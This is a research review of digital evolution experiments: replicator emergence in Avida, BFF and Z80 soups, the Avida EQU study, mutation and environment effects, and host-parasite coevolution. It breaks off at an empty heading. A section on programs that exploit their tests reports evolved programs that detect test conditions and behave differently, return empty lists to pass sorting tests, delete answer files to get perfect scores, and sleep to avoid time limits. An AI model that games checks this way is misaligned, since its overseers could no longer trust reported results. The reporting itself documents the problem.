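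It is far from the only one. *From Entropy to Information* (Adami and LaBar, 2015) tested a billion random programs of 15 instructions and found 58 replicators. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (Nitash C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) then tested every possible program of seven and eight instructions, and *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map of a complex pre-biotic world* (C G and Adami, 2021) did the same for nine. They counted a program as a replicator only if its offspring could reproduce too.

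| Length | Programs tested | Replicators | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | All 8 billion | 0 | – |
| 8 | All 209 billion | 914 | 228 million |
| 9 | All 5.43 trillion | 36,171 | 150 million |
| 15 | 1 billion at random | 58 | 17 million |
| 30 | 1 billion at random | 106 | 9 million |
| 100 | 300 million at random | 17 | 18 million |

These figures can also be expressed as the number of instructions that have to be exactly right. If a replicator needed *k* particular instructions and the rest could be anything, a fraction 26^(−*k*) of random programs would replicate. For programs of eight instructions, 26^(−*k*) = 914/26⁸, so *k* is about 5.9. For programs of 15 instructions, it is about 5.1. Longer programs have more places where a working sequence can sit, but they are also more likely to contain an instruction that ruins it, which may be why the odds stop improving somewhere before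 100 instructions.

The odds of finding a replicator also depend on the language. Avida has separate instructions for copying an instruction, allocating memory for the offspring and splitting the offspring off, and all 914 of the shortest replicators contain all three. Adami and LaBar point out that replicators would be very easy to find if a single instruction copied the whole program.

The frequencies of the instructions also affect how often replicators arise. Adami and LaBar counted how often each instruction occurred in their 58 replicators, generated another billion programs with those frequencies, and found 14,495 replicators, 250 times as many. They still chose each instruction independently, so the gain came only from the change in frequencies.

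### Which replicator comes first

The 914 replicators fall into two classes that repeat the copying step differently. About three quarters jump back to a marked position, and the rest jump by a distance stored in a register. No single mutation turns a member of one class into a member of the other.

C G and colleagues evolved ten populations from each replicator, giving extra processor time to programs that performed any of nine logical operations. Nearly all the replicators became fitter, but only those that jumped to a marked position evolved any of the operations. These replicators also evolved longer genomes, which gave them room for new code. A lineage can therefore begin with a program that replicates well but has little potential to evolve new functions.

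Competition can prevent this if replicators arise often enough. In 200 runs that each began with ten copies of each of the 914 replicators in one population, just three replicators between them founded the winning lineage in 131 runs. These three were the fittest at the start, and they belonged to the more evolvable class. This was lucky, because the fastest copier isn't necessarily the best starting point.

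The starting point may matter less for slightly longer replicators. The largest cluster of eight-instruction replicators linked by single mutations contains 212 of the 914 replicators of that length. At nine instructions, C G and Adami found one cluster containing 27,753 of the 30,547 replicators, counting programs that are rotations of each other once. Most nine-instruction replicators can therefore mutate into one another without passing through a program that cannot reproduce.

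### The 2024 soup

In 2024, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google described an experiment, under the title "Computational Life", in which programs rewrite each other. The programs are tapes of 64 random bytes in BFF, a variant of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. Only a small fraction of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the rest do nothing. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, describe the procedure:

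1. The simulator picks two tapes at random from a large collection, the soup, and joins them into one tape of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the joined tape as a single program, up to a maximum number of steps. The instructions move two heads along the tape and change or copy the bytes under them, so code in one half can overwrite the other half.
3. It cuts the tape in the middle and puts both halves back, with whatever changes they have undergone.
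4. It repeats this with another pair.

The simulator does not score programs or copy them. For a long time the tapes only scramble one another. Eventually one of them contains a short loop that copies its own half over its partner. Both tapes can then do the same to their next partners, and their number grows until they fill most of the soup.

The researchers detected this takeover by compressing the contents of the soup, because near-identical tapes compress much better than random bytes. They concluded that interaction between programs was an effective way to find replicators. But compression reveals a replicator only after it has spread, so an earlier one might have appeared and died out unnoticed.

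### The 2026 reanalysis

In July 2026, Knierim and colleagues, including two members of the original team, introduced a test for individual replicators. The test joins a program to 64 random bytes and runs the pair. It then joins the resulting second half to new random bytes and runs that pair, continuing for five generations. Several chains run in parallel, and the program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes survive reliably. The test has to tolerate some differences because a working replicator may leave unused bytes in its partner unchanged.

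The first replicator appeared in the soup after an average of about 5 million programs, counting two for every interaction. The researchers compared this with random processes in which programs never interact. One version generated entirely new programs, and another kept the old ones and gave each byte a 1% chance of replacement at every step, close to the rate at which interactions change bytes in the soup.

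| How the random bytes were chosen | New programs each time | 1% of bytes replaced each time |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 29 million | 440 million |
| With the frequencies that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million | 19 million |
| Half instructions, half other values | 450,000 | 4.1 million |
| The same, with the value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 | 990,000 |

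With the last distribution, a replicator appeared after about 1/53 as many programs as it took in the soup. The value 64 helps because it can set the two heads one tape apart, so each byte is copied to the matching position in the partner.

So interaction is not an especially powerful way to search, and Knierim and colleagues say it is not a good model of how organisms recombine their genes. Still, the soup needed only about a sixth as many programs as uniform random sampling. When bytes changed gradually, only the two distributions that people had designed did better than the soup, one of them narrowly. The designers knew which bytes were instructions and gave them half the places, while the soup's interactions have to produce a useful mixture without that information.

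A second experiment tested whether replicators arise by assembly, with short copied pieces of code combining into longer ones. The researchers tracked which stretches of code had been copied together and cancelled any interaction that combined pieces beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared, though somewhat later under the tightest limits. Even when the researchers blocked all copying, so that programs could only raise or lower the value of a byte, about 40% of runs produced a replicator within 50 million rounds. The limits did prevent replicators from taking over. Chance and a favourable mixture of bytes are therefore enough to produce a replicator, which then spreads through interaction.

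### A soup with tasks

The replicators that arise in a soup of random programs only copy themselves. In July 2026, Cicala and colleagues added tasks to test whether programs that had begun copying themselves by accident could go on to do something else. They used 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor with no multiplication instruction. The 524,288 programs were divided among 32 niches, each a grid of 128 by 128 cells with its own polynomial to compute. Eighteen of the polynomials were linear, such as 2*n*, ten were quadratic and four were cubic.

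In each round, or epoch, every program had a 1 in 64 chance that a random byte would replace one of its own. The simulator then paired programs, usually with a neighbour but 5% of the time with any program in any niche. It tested the first program of each pair on three inputs between 0 and 15. If all three answers were right, the pair interacted with a probability of

1 − 0.3 × *k*/512

where *k* is the average number of steps the program took and 512 is the maximum. If any answer was wrong, the probability was 0.3. In an interaction, the simulator joined the two programs, ran the result and cut it in half, as in the earlier soup, so the programs still had to do their own copying.

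### How the copiers became compact

The early replicators that filled the whole genome were chains of 16 paired Load and Push instructions, with each pair copying two bytes. The compact replicators that replaced them used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a block of memory. The researchers' minimal version takes four bytes and leaves 28 free for other code.

LDIR replicators also took over when there were no tasks, because they survive mutations better. They took longer, even though every pair then interacted. Tasks sped up the takeover because programs could use the free space to earn more interactions.

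To test whether the result depended on the convenience of LDIR, the researchers disabled it and two related instructions. A method based on LDD then emerged in the population. LDD copies only one byte at a time, so it needs an explicit loop, and the researchers' test version took 11 bytes. With tasks, LDD replicators slowly but consistently replaced the Load–Push ones, whereas without tasks the change was still incomplete after 10 million epochs. The opportunity to solve tasks had thus led to a more complicated copying method that selection for copying alone hardly favoured.

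The penalty for extra steps led programs to stop as soon as they had the answer, and a minority evolved to behave differently in tests and interactions. The simulator put the input in a register called D during a test but set D to zero during an interaction, and these programs used the difference as a signal. In a program that computes *n*², the two bytes of the LDIR instruction normally serve as part of a memory address within another instruction, so no copying takes place. When D is zero, the program jumps into the middle of that other instruction, and the same two bytes run as LDIR.

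### Hard tasks and linked niches

Cicala and colleagues counted a task as solved when at least a tenth of the programs in its niche gave the right answer for all 16 inputs. When they isolated the niches from each other, the programs solved only linear tasks. Larger populations did not help. When each task had its own population of 524,288 programs, 32 times the size of a niche, the programs solved at most 15 of the easiest tasks. Rewarding answers for being close did not help either, so the failure was not due to an all-or-nothing test giving selection too little to act on.

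When 5% of pairings were between niches, populations solved quadratic and sometimes cubic tasks. Code that had evolved for an easy polynomial could enter a niche with a harder one and keep evolving there. Populations solved fewer tasks when 50% of pairings were between niches.

Solutions tended to descend from particular niches, not always in the order a teacher would choose. The researchers traced a common route from 2*n* to *n*² + *n*, then 2*n*² + *n* and *n*³ + *n*² + *n*. The whole population did markedly better on quadratic and cubic tasks when given these tasks in this order than when it began with *n*, *n*² and *n*³. The tracing records only the last solved niche that a lineage received material from, and the useful code may have evolved elsewhere.

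### The cost of self-copying

The researchers also ran a version in which the simulator copied programs exactly, with everything else unchanged. They ran each version 2,000 times, for a million epochs.

| Tasks | Solved by self-copying programs | Solved when the simulator copied them |
|---|---|---|
| 18 linear | In most runs | In most runs |
| 10 quadratic | In about 50–60% of runs | In over 96% of runs, on average |
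| 4 cubic | In 3.8–7.0% of runs | In 21.0–30.8% of runs |

Programs that copy themselves have less space for the task and can damage their offspring by mutating the copying code. They reached the same solutions by a wider variety of routes, and adding mutation to the version without self-copying did not produce the same variety. This variety did not lead to more solutions, so replication that evolves by itself is a handicap for someone who wants programs that compute polynomials.

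Progress mostly stopped at the cubics. Cicala and colleagues blame the 32-byte limit in part, and programs also had no way to cooperate on a task. The limit was less strict than it seemed, however. In an experiment with 64 niches and polynomials of up to the sixth degree, one program evolved that computes *n*⁶ + *n*² + *n* exactly and still copies itself. It saves space by treating the formula as

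*n*(1 + *n*(1 + *n*⁴))

so that it can keep a single running total, multiply it by *n* five times and add 1 on two of the passes. Adding tasks had raised the ceiling without adding a byte.

### What remains of the complexity threshold

Four bytes that copy a 32-byte program are not a fair test of von Neumann's guess that the threshold was in the millions of parts, because the soups, like Tierra, come with the processor already built. They also supply an instruction for copying and a partner's memory to copy into. With all that supplied, replicators are common enough to arise by chance, and copying doesn't require crossing a high threshold.

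The part of his argument about extra machinery holds up better. In his terms, a Load–Push program consists entirely of the copier and has no room for the addition *p*, while an LDIR program can devote most of its genome to *p*.

What *p* then becomes depends on what its environment rewards. Cicala and colleagues changed one byte of the program for *n*⁶ + *n*² + *n*, and it then computed a polynomial of degree 14. At the study's usual mutation rate, a niche of 16,384 such programs would produce that change about once every 32 epochs. But no niche had that polynomial as its task, so the mutant would fail its test and get fewer chances to copy itself than its parent.

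## Avida: how rewards for simple functions lead to complex ones

Unlike Tierra, Avida usually gives organisms extra processor time for doing something besides copying themselves, such as computing logic functions. The best-known Avida experiment tested whether such rewards could lead organisms to evolve a function far too complicated for a single mutation to produce.

### How an organism gains processor time

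An Avida organism's virtual processor stores 32-bit numbers in three registers and two stacks. When the organism reproduces, its offspring takes a nearby grid cell and kills the occupant.

An organism receives processor time in proportion to the length of its genome, as in Tierra's length-neutral setting, multiplied by a reward for each logic function it performs. To get a reward, it must read in two 32-bit numbers, combine them and output the answer with all 32 bits correct. It can get the reward for each function only once in its lifetime.

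Avida's language has a single logic instruction, *nand*, which gives 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else. Every other logic function can be built from NANDs, and Avida's developers judge a function's difficulty by the smallest number it needs (Devosoft, *Design of Logic Environments*). In the standard scheme, performing a function that needs *n* NANDs multiplies an organism's time by 2*ⁿ*. The table shows the nine rewarded functions, with the answer each gives when A = 1100 and B = 1010.

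| Function | Gives 1 where | Answer | NANDs | Time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | A is 0 | 0011 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 0111 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | A and B are both 1 | 1000 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 1101 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one is 1 | 1110 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 0100 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both are 0 | 0001 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | A and B differ | 0110 | 4 | 16 |
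| EQU | A and B are equal | 1001 | 5 | 32 |

EQU is the hardest of the nine. It takes five NANDs:

1. A NAND B: 1100 and 1010 give 0111.
2. B NAND the first result: 1010 and 0111 give 1101.
3. A NAND the first result: 1100 and 0111 give 1011.
4. The second result NAND the third: 1101 and 1011 give 0110.
5. The fourth result NAND itself: 0110 and 0110 give 1001.

The final answer has a 1 in the first and last positions, where A and B match. The first intermediate result is the answer to NAND, the second and third are answers to OR_N (with A and B swapped in the third), and the fourth is the answer to XOR, so an organism that can do only part of the calculation can still earn rewards.

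The shortest EQU program that people managed to write has 19 instructions and cannot replicate. Only five of the instructions are NANDs. The other 14 read the inputs, move numbers between registers or output the answer.

### The 2003 experiment

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started each population with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could replicate but performed none of the nine functions. Fifteen of the 50 instructions in its genome handled replication, and the other 35 were copies of an instruction that did nothing. On average, copying replaced one instruction in 400 with a random one, and each offspring also had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. Each run lasted nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's rate of replication.

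| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines 36 sets of rewards, one for each way of leaving out one or two of the eight simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once under each set, so it did not depend on a reward for any particular function or pair of functions. The fall from 46% to 34% could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

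When only EQU earned a reward, none of the 50 populations evolved it, even though they tried more genomes, an average of 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards. This result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%. The experiment also did not test rewards for only one to five of the simpler functions, so it does not show how few would have been enough.

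The 23 successful populations reached EQU in different ways. Their lineages went through between 51 and 721 steps before EQU appeared, counting only the generations in which an offspring differed from its parent. The parents of the first EQU organisms already performed between four and eight of the simpler functions. To find out how much code EQU used, Lenski and colleagues replaced each instruction in turn with one that did nothing. Between 17 and 43 instructions were essential, with a median of 28. The genome with 17 had some redundant code, which this test misses, so its count fell below the 19 instructions of the handwritten program.

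### The lineage that reached EQU at step 111

Lenski and colleagues' supplementary information lists every change in one successful lineage up to the first EQU organism. These are some of the main steps:

| Step | Gained | Lost | Fitness multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | NAND | – | 2.01 |
| 20 | OR_N | NAND | 2.01 |
| 42 | AND_N | – | 8.00 |
| 56 | NOR | AND | 4.00 |
| 110 | – | NAND | 0.49 |
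| 111 | EQU | AND | 8.00 |

The rewards account for nearly all of these jumps. At step 20, for example, the lineage lost a reward of 2 and gained one of 4, so its fitness doubled. Such exchanges were common because new functions often reused code from old ones. In most of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU also destroyed at least one simpler function.

The mutation at step 111 replaced an input–output instruction with one that stores a number on a stack. That one change was enough to produce EQU only because the other instructions EQU needed were already in place. The new organism had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed its ability to perform EQU. Of those 35, 27 had evolved since the ancestor, all but one of them before EQU appeared. Twenty-two of the 35 were also necessary for simpler functions.

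The mutation at step 110 had cut fitness by half. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genome, and EQU arose in a descendant of one of them. The harmful change was necessary there rather than coincidental, because EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed the mutation in the first organism to perform EQU. In five of the 23 populations, the last step before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that step.

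Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, explain why this can happen. If a mutation arises at rate *μ*₁ and reduces fitness by a fraction *s*, its carriers last about 1/*s* generations. If a second mutation that rescues them arises at rate *μ*₂, the pair appears at a rate of about *μ*₁*μ*₂/*s* per organism per generation. In this experiment, the chance of a given substitution at a given position was 0.0025/25, or 0.0001. With *s* = 0.5, a given pair would appear about 2 × 10⁻⁸ times per organism per generation, or roughly once per run in a population of 3,600. At a tenth of the mutation rate, the pair would be a hundred times rarer. Barton and Zuidema add that most real organisms mutate too slowly at each position for selection to act on such pairs often.

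### The objection that the experimenters built the staircase

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions that EQU could build on. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such rewards, since Darwin's explanation of complex organs depends on useful intermediate stages. EQU never evolved without such stages.

Winston Ewert, William Dembski and Robert Marks, who are associated with the intelligent design movement, made the complaint a formal argument in 2009. It rests on a theorem, discussed in *Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009), that no search method does better than random sampling when averaged over all possible problems, unless it uses information about the target or the structure of the search space. They argued that if Avida finds EQU more often than random sampling would, the extra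 success must have a source, and they identified the rewards for simpler functions as one. They put the difficulty of finding EQU blindly at about 40 bits, or odds of about one in a trillion. They also reported that a simple evolutionary search written for the task reached EQU with far less computation than Avida.

Their main factual point is right, and the 0 out of 50 result had already shown it. If their estimate of the odds is roughly correct, a sample of 12.2 million random programs would include one that performs EQU about once in 90,000 tries, whereas Avida evolved one in nearly half of its runs. Their finding about efficiency is also plausible, since self-copying was a handicap in the Z80 niches too.

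However, the rewards specify only what an organism should output, not which instructions would produce it. Nobody supplied the 35 instructions that the lineage used, and different populations found different programs. The experimenters also rewarded every one- and two-input logic function except trivial ones, such as repeating an input, rather than selecting only those that would help with EQU. The theorem does not count against evolution in a structured environment, because it averages over all possible problems, in most of which similar programs have unrelated scores. *The Panda's Thumb's Evolving Complex Stuff (2004)* adds that the evolved EQU programs are "irreducibly complex" as the biochemist Michael Behe defined the term, because they stop working if any one of several interacting parts is removed. Evolution can therefore produce such systems through stages that were useful for something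 else.

The experiment does not show that useful intermediate stages exist wherever a complex function would be valuable. Barton and Zuidema call whether they do the crucial issue, and population genetics cannot settle it without a realistic model of the fitness landscape. For program improvement, the result shows that self-copying programs can reach complex functions without being told how if simpler functions along the way are rewarded, but in this experiment people had set up those rewards.

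The steps also brought unusually large gains in fitness. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* points out that a single beneficial mutation in Avida can increase fitness by between 100% and 3,100%, which is extremely rare in nature. This makes Avida a poor guide to how fast real organisms gain complex functions, but an experimenter who wants better programs can still offer large rewards.

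### The ceiling

The rewards also limit how far the process can go. An organism that performs all nine functions has its processor time multiplied by 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 8 × 8 × 16 × 16 × 32, which is 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million. The lineage above stayed at this maximum from step 306 onward. It could still become fitter by copying itself more efficiently, but new functions would bring no further reward.

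The experimenter can raise the limit by extending the list. Devosoft calculates that adding logic functions with three inputs would contribute 68 more, for a total of 77, the size of the larger logic environment that Bryson and Ofria used. Even with their improved language, typical populations in that environment still had many rewards left to gain, so the number of available rewards was not what limited them.

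### Harmful mutations as stepping stones

Lenski and colleagues had shown that a harmful mutation was sometimes necessary for a particular EQU program, but the population might have evolved EQU another way without it. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) tested this by banning harmful mutations. The simulator ran each mutated offspring in isolation and compared its fitness with its parent's. If the mutation was harmful, the simulator undid it or replaced it with another.

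One set of Covert's runs had 50 populations for each version of the ban, with up to 10,000 organisms per population. Genomes had a fixed length of 50 instructions, and a quarter of births involved a mutation. After about 45,000 generations, the populations allowed harmful mutations had significantly higher fitness than those under any version of the ban. Enforcing the ban by undoing harmful mutations lowers the total mutation rate, while replacing them makes other kinds more common, including lethal ones. These side effects probably do not explain the result, because it was the same with both methods and when the simulator also replaced lethal mutations.

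A few populations under each ban did as well as the best unrestricted ones, so routes without harmful steps existed, but most populations did not find them in time. Banning neutral mutations had a smaller effect, partly because populations could instead use harmful mutations followed by compensating ones. Banning both kinds left populations hardly able to adapt. The benefit of harmful mutations shrank or disappeared when the researchers substantially raised or lowered the mutation rate, but it remained when they introduced sexual recombination.

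Most harmful mutations still lead to no improvement. Covert has written that nobody can predict which ones will be useful, and that without these rare cases evolution may stall for very long periods. A designer who filters out every change that makes a program worse may therefore also remove some routes to better programs.

Changing what the environment rewards can also make further improvement possible. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* describes an experiment in which selection against AND helped some populations improve at EQU. The two functions shared code, and losing AND would normally have reduced fitness too much. With AND no longer an advantage, populations could cross what would have been a fitness valley and reach a higher peak.

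### Changing environments and evolvability

*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an environment that changes repeatedly makes organisms better at adapting. The experiment used two sets of three logic functions. Performing a function from the currently rewarded set doubled an organism's processor time, while performing one from the other set reduced it by 20%. The rewarded set stayed the same in some populations and switched about every 3, 30 or 300 generations in others. In a further group, the experimenters redrew the rewards and penalties at random about every 30 generations.

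Each group had 20 populations of up to 22,500 organisms with 100-instruction genomes. The populations evolved for about 30,000 generations. The researchers then took the most common genome in each population, generated every mutant that differed from it by one or two instructions (over three million per genome), and counted those that were perfectly adapted to the other set of rewards.

| Rewards | Median number of mutants adapted to the other set |
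|---|---|
| First set throughout | 1 |
| Switched about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Switched about every 30 generations | 45,802.5 |
| Random, about every 30 generations | 16 |

In populations whose environment switched every 30 generations, about 1.5% of mutants were already suited to the other environment. After a switch, the lineages that eventually won took a median of three updates to adapt, less than a third of a generation. They had evolved to stay near a boundary in genome space, where one or two mutations could switch them from one set of functions to the other.

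This ability did not help with new problems. When the researchers moved the organisms to an environment with 127 new tasks, those from changing environments did no better than those from constant ones when mutation rates were equal. Their evolvability was closer to a memory of the two environments they had evolved in than to a general ability to adapt.

In a second experiment, mutation rates could evolve too, because each offspring inherited its parent's rate with a small random change. The rate started at 0.001 per instruction copied. The final median was 0.00092 when rewards switched every 30 generations and 0.0000074, about 125 times lower, when they were constant. This time, history did affect performance on the 127 new tasks. Descendants of the original ancestor evolved a median of 30 tasks, compared with 42.3 for populations whose rewards had switched every 30 generations and 17.9 for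 those whose rewards had switched every 3. Transferring the evolved mutation rates to organisms from the first experiment reproduced the differences between groups, so the rates were the main cause.

Constant rewards thus made organisms worse at learning new tasks, because selection for accurate copying removed the variation they would later need. Kumawat and colleagues caution that they deliberately made the two environments conflict, which prevented organisms from evolving to do well in both. Researchers at the University of Vermont compared artificial organisms in 105 kinds of variable environment, and Space Daily reported in December 2025 that environmental change led some populations to higher fitness peaks but kept others from reaching them.

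### Programs that exploit their tests

The reward for EQU is hard to earn by accident, since a random 32-bit output would be right only about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Other tests have had loopholes, and evolution has often found them. Lehman and colleagues collected examples from many researchers in a paper first released in 2018 and published in a journal in 2020.

While studying mutational robustness, Ofria wanted to prevent organisms from evolving faster replication, so he had Avida run each new mutant in an isolated test environment and delete it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Avida did not delete these mutants because they did not replicate faster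 than their parents in the test.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform rewarded functions only some of the time, depending on the random numbers. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test by appearing slow, and if it passed, it could replicate faster afterwards. He finally closed the loophole by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that became faster than its ancestors. The programs in the Z80 niches that behaved differently in tests and interactions had evolved a similar trick, though it did not hide anything from an experimenter.

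The same problem arises when an outer loop does the copying. GenProg repairs faulty software by altering it at random and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. In one trial, the faulty program was supposed to sort lists of numbers, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order.

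In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to it and to others in the population, although they were still broken. The researchers discovered this only when they inspected the programs by hand. In a third project, the researchers limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

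## Coevolution of hosts and parasites as a source of new functions

A population evolving against a fixed test has nothing more to gain once its programs pass, and it can get stuck on a local peak long before then. In coevolution, two populations evolve against each other, so the success of each depends on the other. If most hosts use the same imperfect method, parasites that exploit its weakness spread, and the method loses its advantage. This lowers the peak on the hosts' fitness landscape, and variants that used to be worse may now be better.

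### Sorting networks and evolving test cases

*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) applied this idea to sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which compares the items in two positions and swaps them if they are out of order. Three items can be sorted by comparing positions 1 and 3, then 1 and 2, then 2 and 3. The list 3, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 3 and then 1, 2, 3, and the last comparator changes nothing.

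The aim is to use as few comparators as possible. For 16 items, the smallest known number fell from 65 in 1962 to 63, then 62, and finally 60, which M. W. Green achieved in 1969. Experts had thought the minimum was 65, and later 63.

Hillis bred 65,536 sorting networks on a grid, where each mated with its neighbours. He supplied the 32 comparators with which most of the best networks begin, leaving at least 28 for evolution to find. He scored each network by the share of a random sample of lists that it sorted correctly. The populations usually stopped improving after a few hundred generations, and the best network that evolved had 65 comparators.

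One problem was that most of the tests had become too easy. Easy tests can miss a faulty network. Without its last comparator, the three-item network still sorts seven of the eight possible lists of 0s and 1s, failing only on 0, 1, 0. It would pass most random tests but fail every test that used 0, 1, 0.

Hillis therefore let the tests evolve too. Each location on the grid also held a parasite, a set of 10 to 20 test lists. The network scored by sorting those lists, and the parasite scored by including lists that the network failed to sort. The best network now had 61 comparators, and the populations showed no tendency to get stuck even after tens of thousands of generations. That was one comparator more than Green's record, which still stands. Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* gives 60 as the smallest known size and 57 as the proven lower bound.

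Hillis did not report how many runs he made. Part of the gain may have come from running the populations for longer, which he could do because evolved tests needed less computing time. He had tried changing the tests over time without evolving them but gave no results, so his paper does not show how much of the benefit came from coevolution and how much from changing the tests alone.

### Parasites in Avida

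Tierra's parasites ran their neighbours' copying code, whereas parasites in Avida live inside a host and take its processor time, 80% of it in the main experiments. A parasite can infect a host only if both perform at least one of the same logic functions, though they can use completely different code to do so.

Hosts cannot escape parasites by performing no functions, because they need at least one to obtain the resource that lets them reproduce. A host that performs only NOT becomes resistant to a NOT parasite by losing NOT and gaining another function. Bacteria face a similar problem when a virus attaches to the surface receptors they use to take in nutrients. Resistance can also slow a host's reproduction because, as Fortuna and colleagues point out, harder functions need longer genomes, which take longer to copy.

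Zaman, Devangam and Ofria (2011), in *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity*, compared 50 populations that had parasites with 50 that did not. They classified hosts by which of the nine functions they performed and measured diversity with the Shannon index,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of hosts of type *i*. If *n* types are equally common, *H* = ln *n*. Parasites raised *H* by 1.784, equivalent to about six times as many equally common types. When the researchers switched off mutation halfway through, the difference was still 1.15, or about three times as many types. Parasites therefore helped to preserve existing variety as well as to produce more of it, probably because they spread fastest on whichever hosts are most common.

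### Parasites and complex functions

A diverse population may still consist of simple organisms. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) tested whether parasites also lead hosts to evolve harder functions. All nine functions gave access to the same resource, and harder ones brought no extra reward, whereas the 2003 experiment on EQU rewarded them more. Hosts and parasites both started with only NOT. The researchers measured a host's complexity by the number of NAND operations its hardest function needed, from one for NOT to five for EQU.

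| Treatment | What happened to the parasites | Host complexity |
|---|---|---|
| No parasites | There were none | Rose slowly, and 0 of 50 populations evolved EQU |
| Coevolution | They evolved along with the hosts | Rose highest, and 17 of 50 populations evolved EQU |
| Cured | The researchers removed them halfway through | Ended between the first two |
| Frozen | Their mix of genomes stayed as it had been halfway through an earlier run | Ended between the first two |
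| Replayed | Their mix changed as it had in an earlier run | Ended between the first two |

Complexity rose a little even without parasites. Hosts with only one function could not reproduce if they lost it, so random change could only maintain or increase their complexity.

The rise was larger with parasites because individual parasites often came to perform four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one. A host that returned to an old function could therefore still be infected, and it could escape only by evolving a function that few parasites could perform, usually a more difficult one. Otherwise, the two populations could have switched between NOT and NAND forever. EQU gives no special protection, since a parasite that performs EQU can infect an EQU host just as a NOT parasite infects a NOT host.

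Zaman and his colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the populations with one host and one parasite at a time. In each of 50 rounds, they picked a mutant host that resisted the current parasite, then a mutant parasite that could infect that host. Under these conditions, parasites gained little from being able to infect earlier hosts. Host complexity ended up no higher than in populations without parasites.

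The frozen and replayed treatments tested whether a varied or changing environment alone could explain the hosts' greater complexity. In both, the simulator gave each newborn parasite a genome from a saved list instead of its parent's. In the replayed treatment, it updated the list every 1,000 time units to match the earlier run, so the hosts faced the same kind of changes, but the parasites could not respond to the hosts. Hosts in both treatments became more complex than those without parasites, but significantly less complex than those in the coevolution treatment. Environmental change therefore accounts for only part of the increase in complexity.

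The replayed treatment is the weaker of these two controls. Hosts eliminated the parasites in 30 of its populations, compared with 12 under coevolution, so some hosts faced no parasites for part of the run. The frozen parasites died out in only three of 49 populations, but complexity there was still lower than under coevolution.

Coevolution also changed the effects of mutations. The researchers generated every single-instruction mutant of the most common host in each population. Mutations that swapped one function for another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites, and still significantly more common among hosts that performed identical functions. A single swap can let a host escape a parasite, so lineages in which these mutations are common are more likely to survive. This is a limited kind of evolvability, like that of Kumawat and colleagues' organisms,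 because the researchers counted only swaps among the nine functions.

There is evidence of a similar process in living organisms. Gupta, Zaman and colleagues (2022) studied lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli*, in *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes*.

### Stringmol and the importance of space

Avida's parasites need hosts but can't destroy the machinery of reproduction. In systems where replicators depend on each other for copying, parasites can make the whole system collapse. Simon Hickinbotham, Susan Stepney and Paulien Hogeweg studied this danger in Stringmol, where the "molecules" are strings of program instructions. Two strings bind where their sequences match and then run as a program, which may copy one of them. A parasite is a string that gets copied by its partner but can't copy that partner in return.

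Stepney and Hickinbotham (2021) explain in *What is a Parasite?* that researchers had expected parasites to make replicators copy faster and faster, until too few replicators remained and the population died out. This can happen when any string can meet any other. Hickinbotham and his colleagues instead placed the strings on a grid, where they could react only with their neighbours and new strings went into adjacent empty cells. In some runs, the resulting spatial patterns prevented extinction, and copying slowed while the populations grew.

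Space helps because a parasite can exploit only the replicators near it. When it has used them up, their patch collapses, and strings from elsewhere can move into the empty cells. A slow replicator among partners that copy it can then leave more descendants than a fast one among parasites. In Tierra, by contrast, programs usually succeeded by being shorter and so copying themselves sooner.

The surviving Stringmol populations also became more complicated. They developed networks of strings that copied one another, methods of copying that involved more than two strings, and movement across the grid. Some strings were parasites on one partner and replicators with another. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) describes a later analysis that found a range of possibly open-ended innovations in the contest between replicators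 and parasites. But the innovations it mentions were ways of countering parasites, not functions useful for anything else.

### When programs stop stealing from each other

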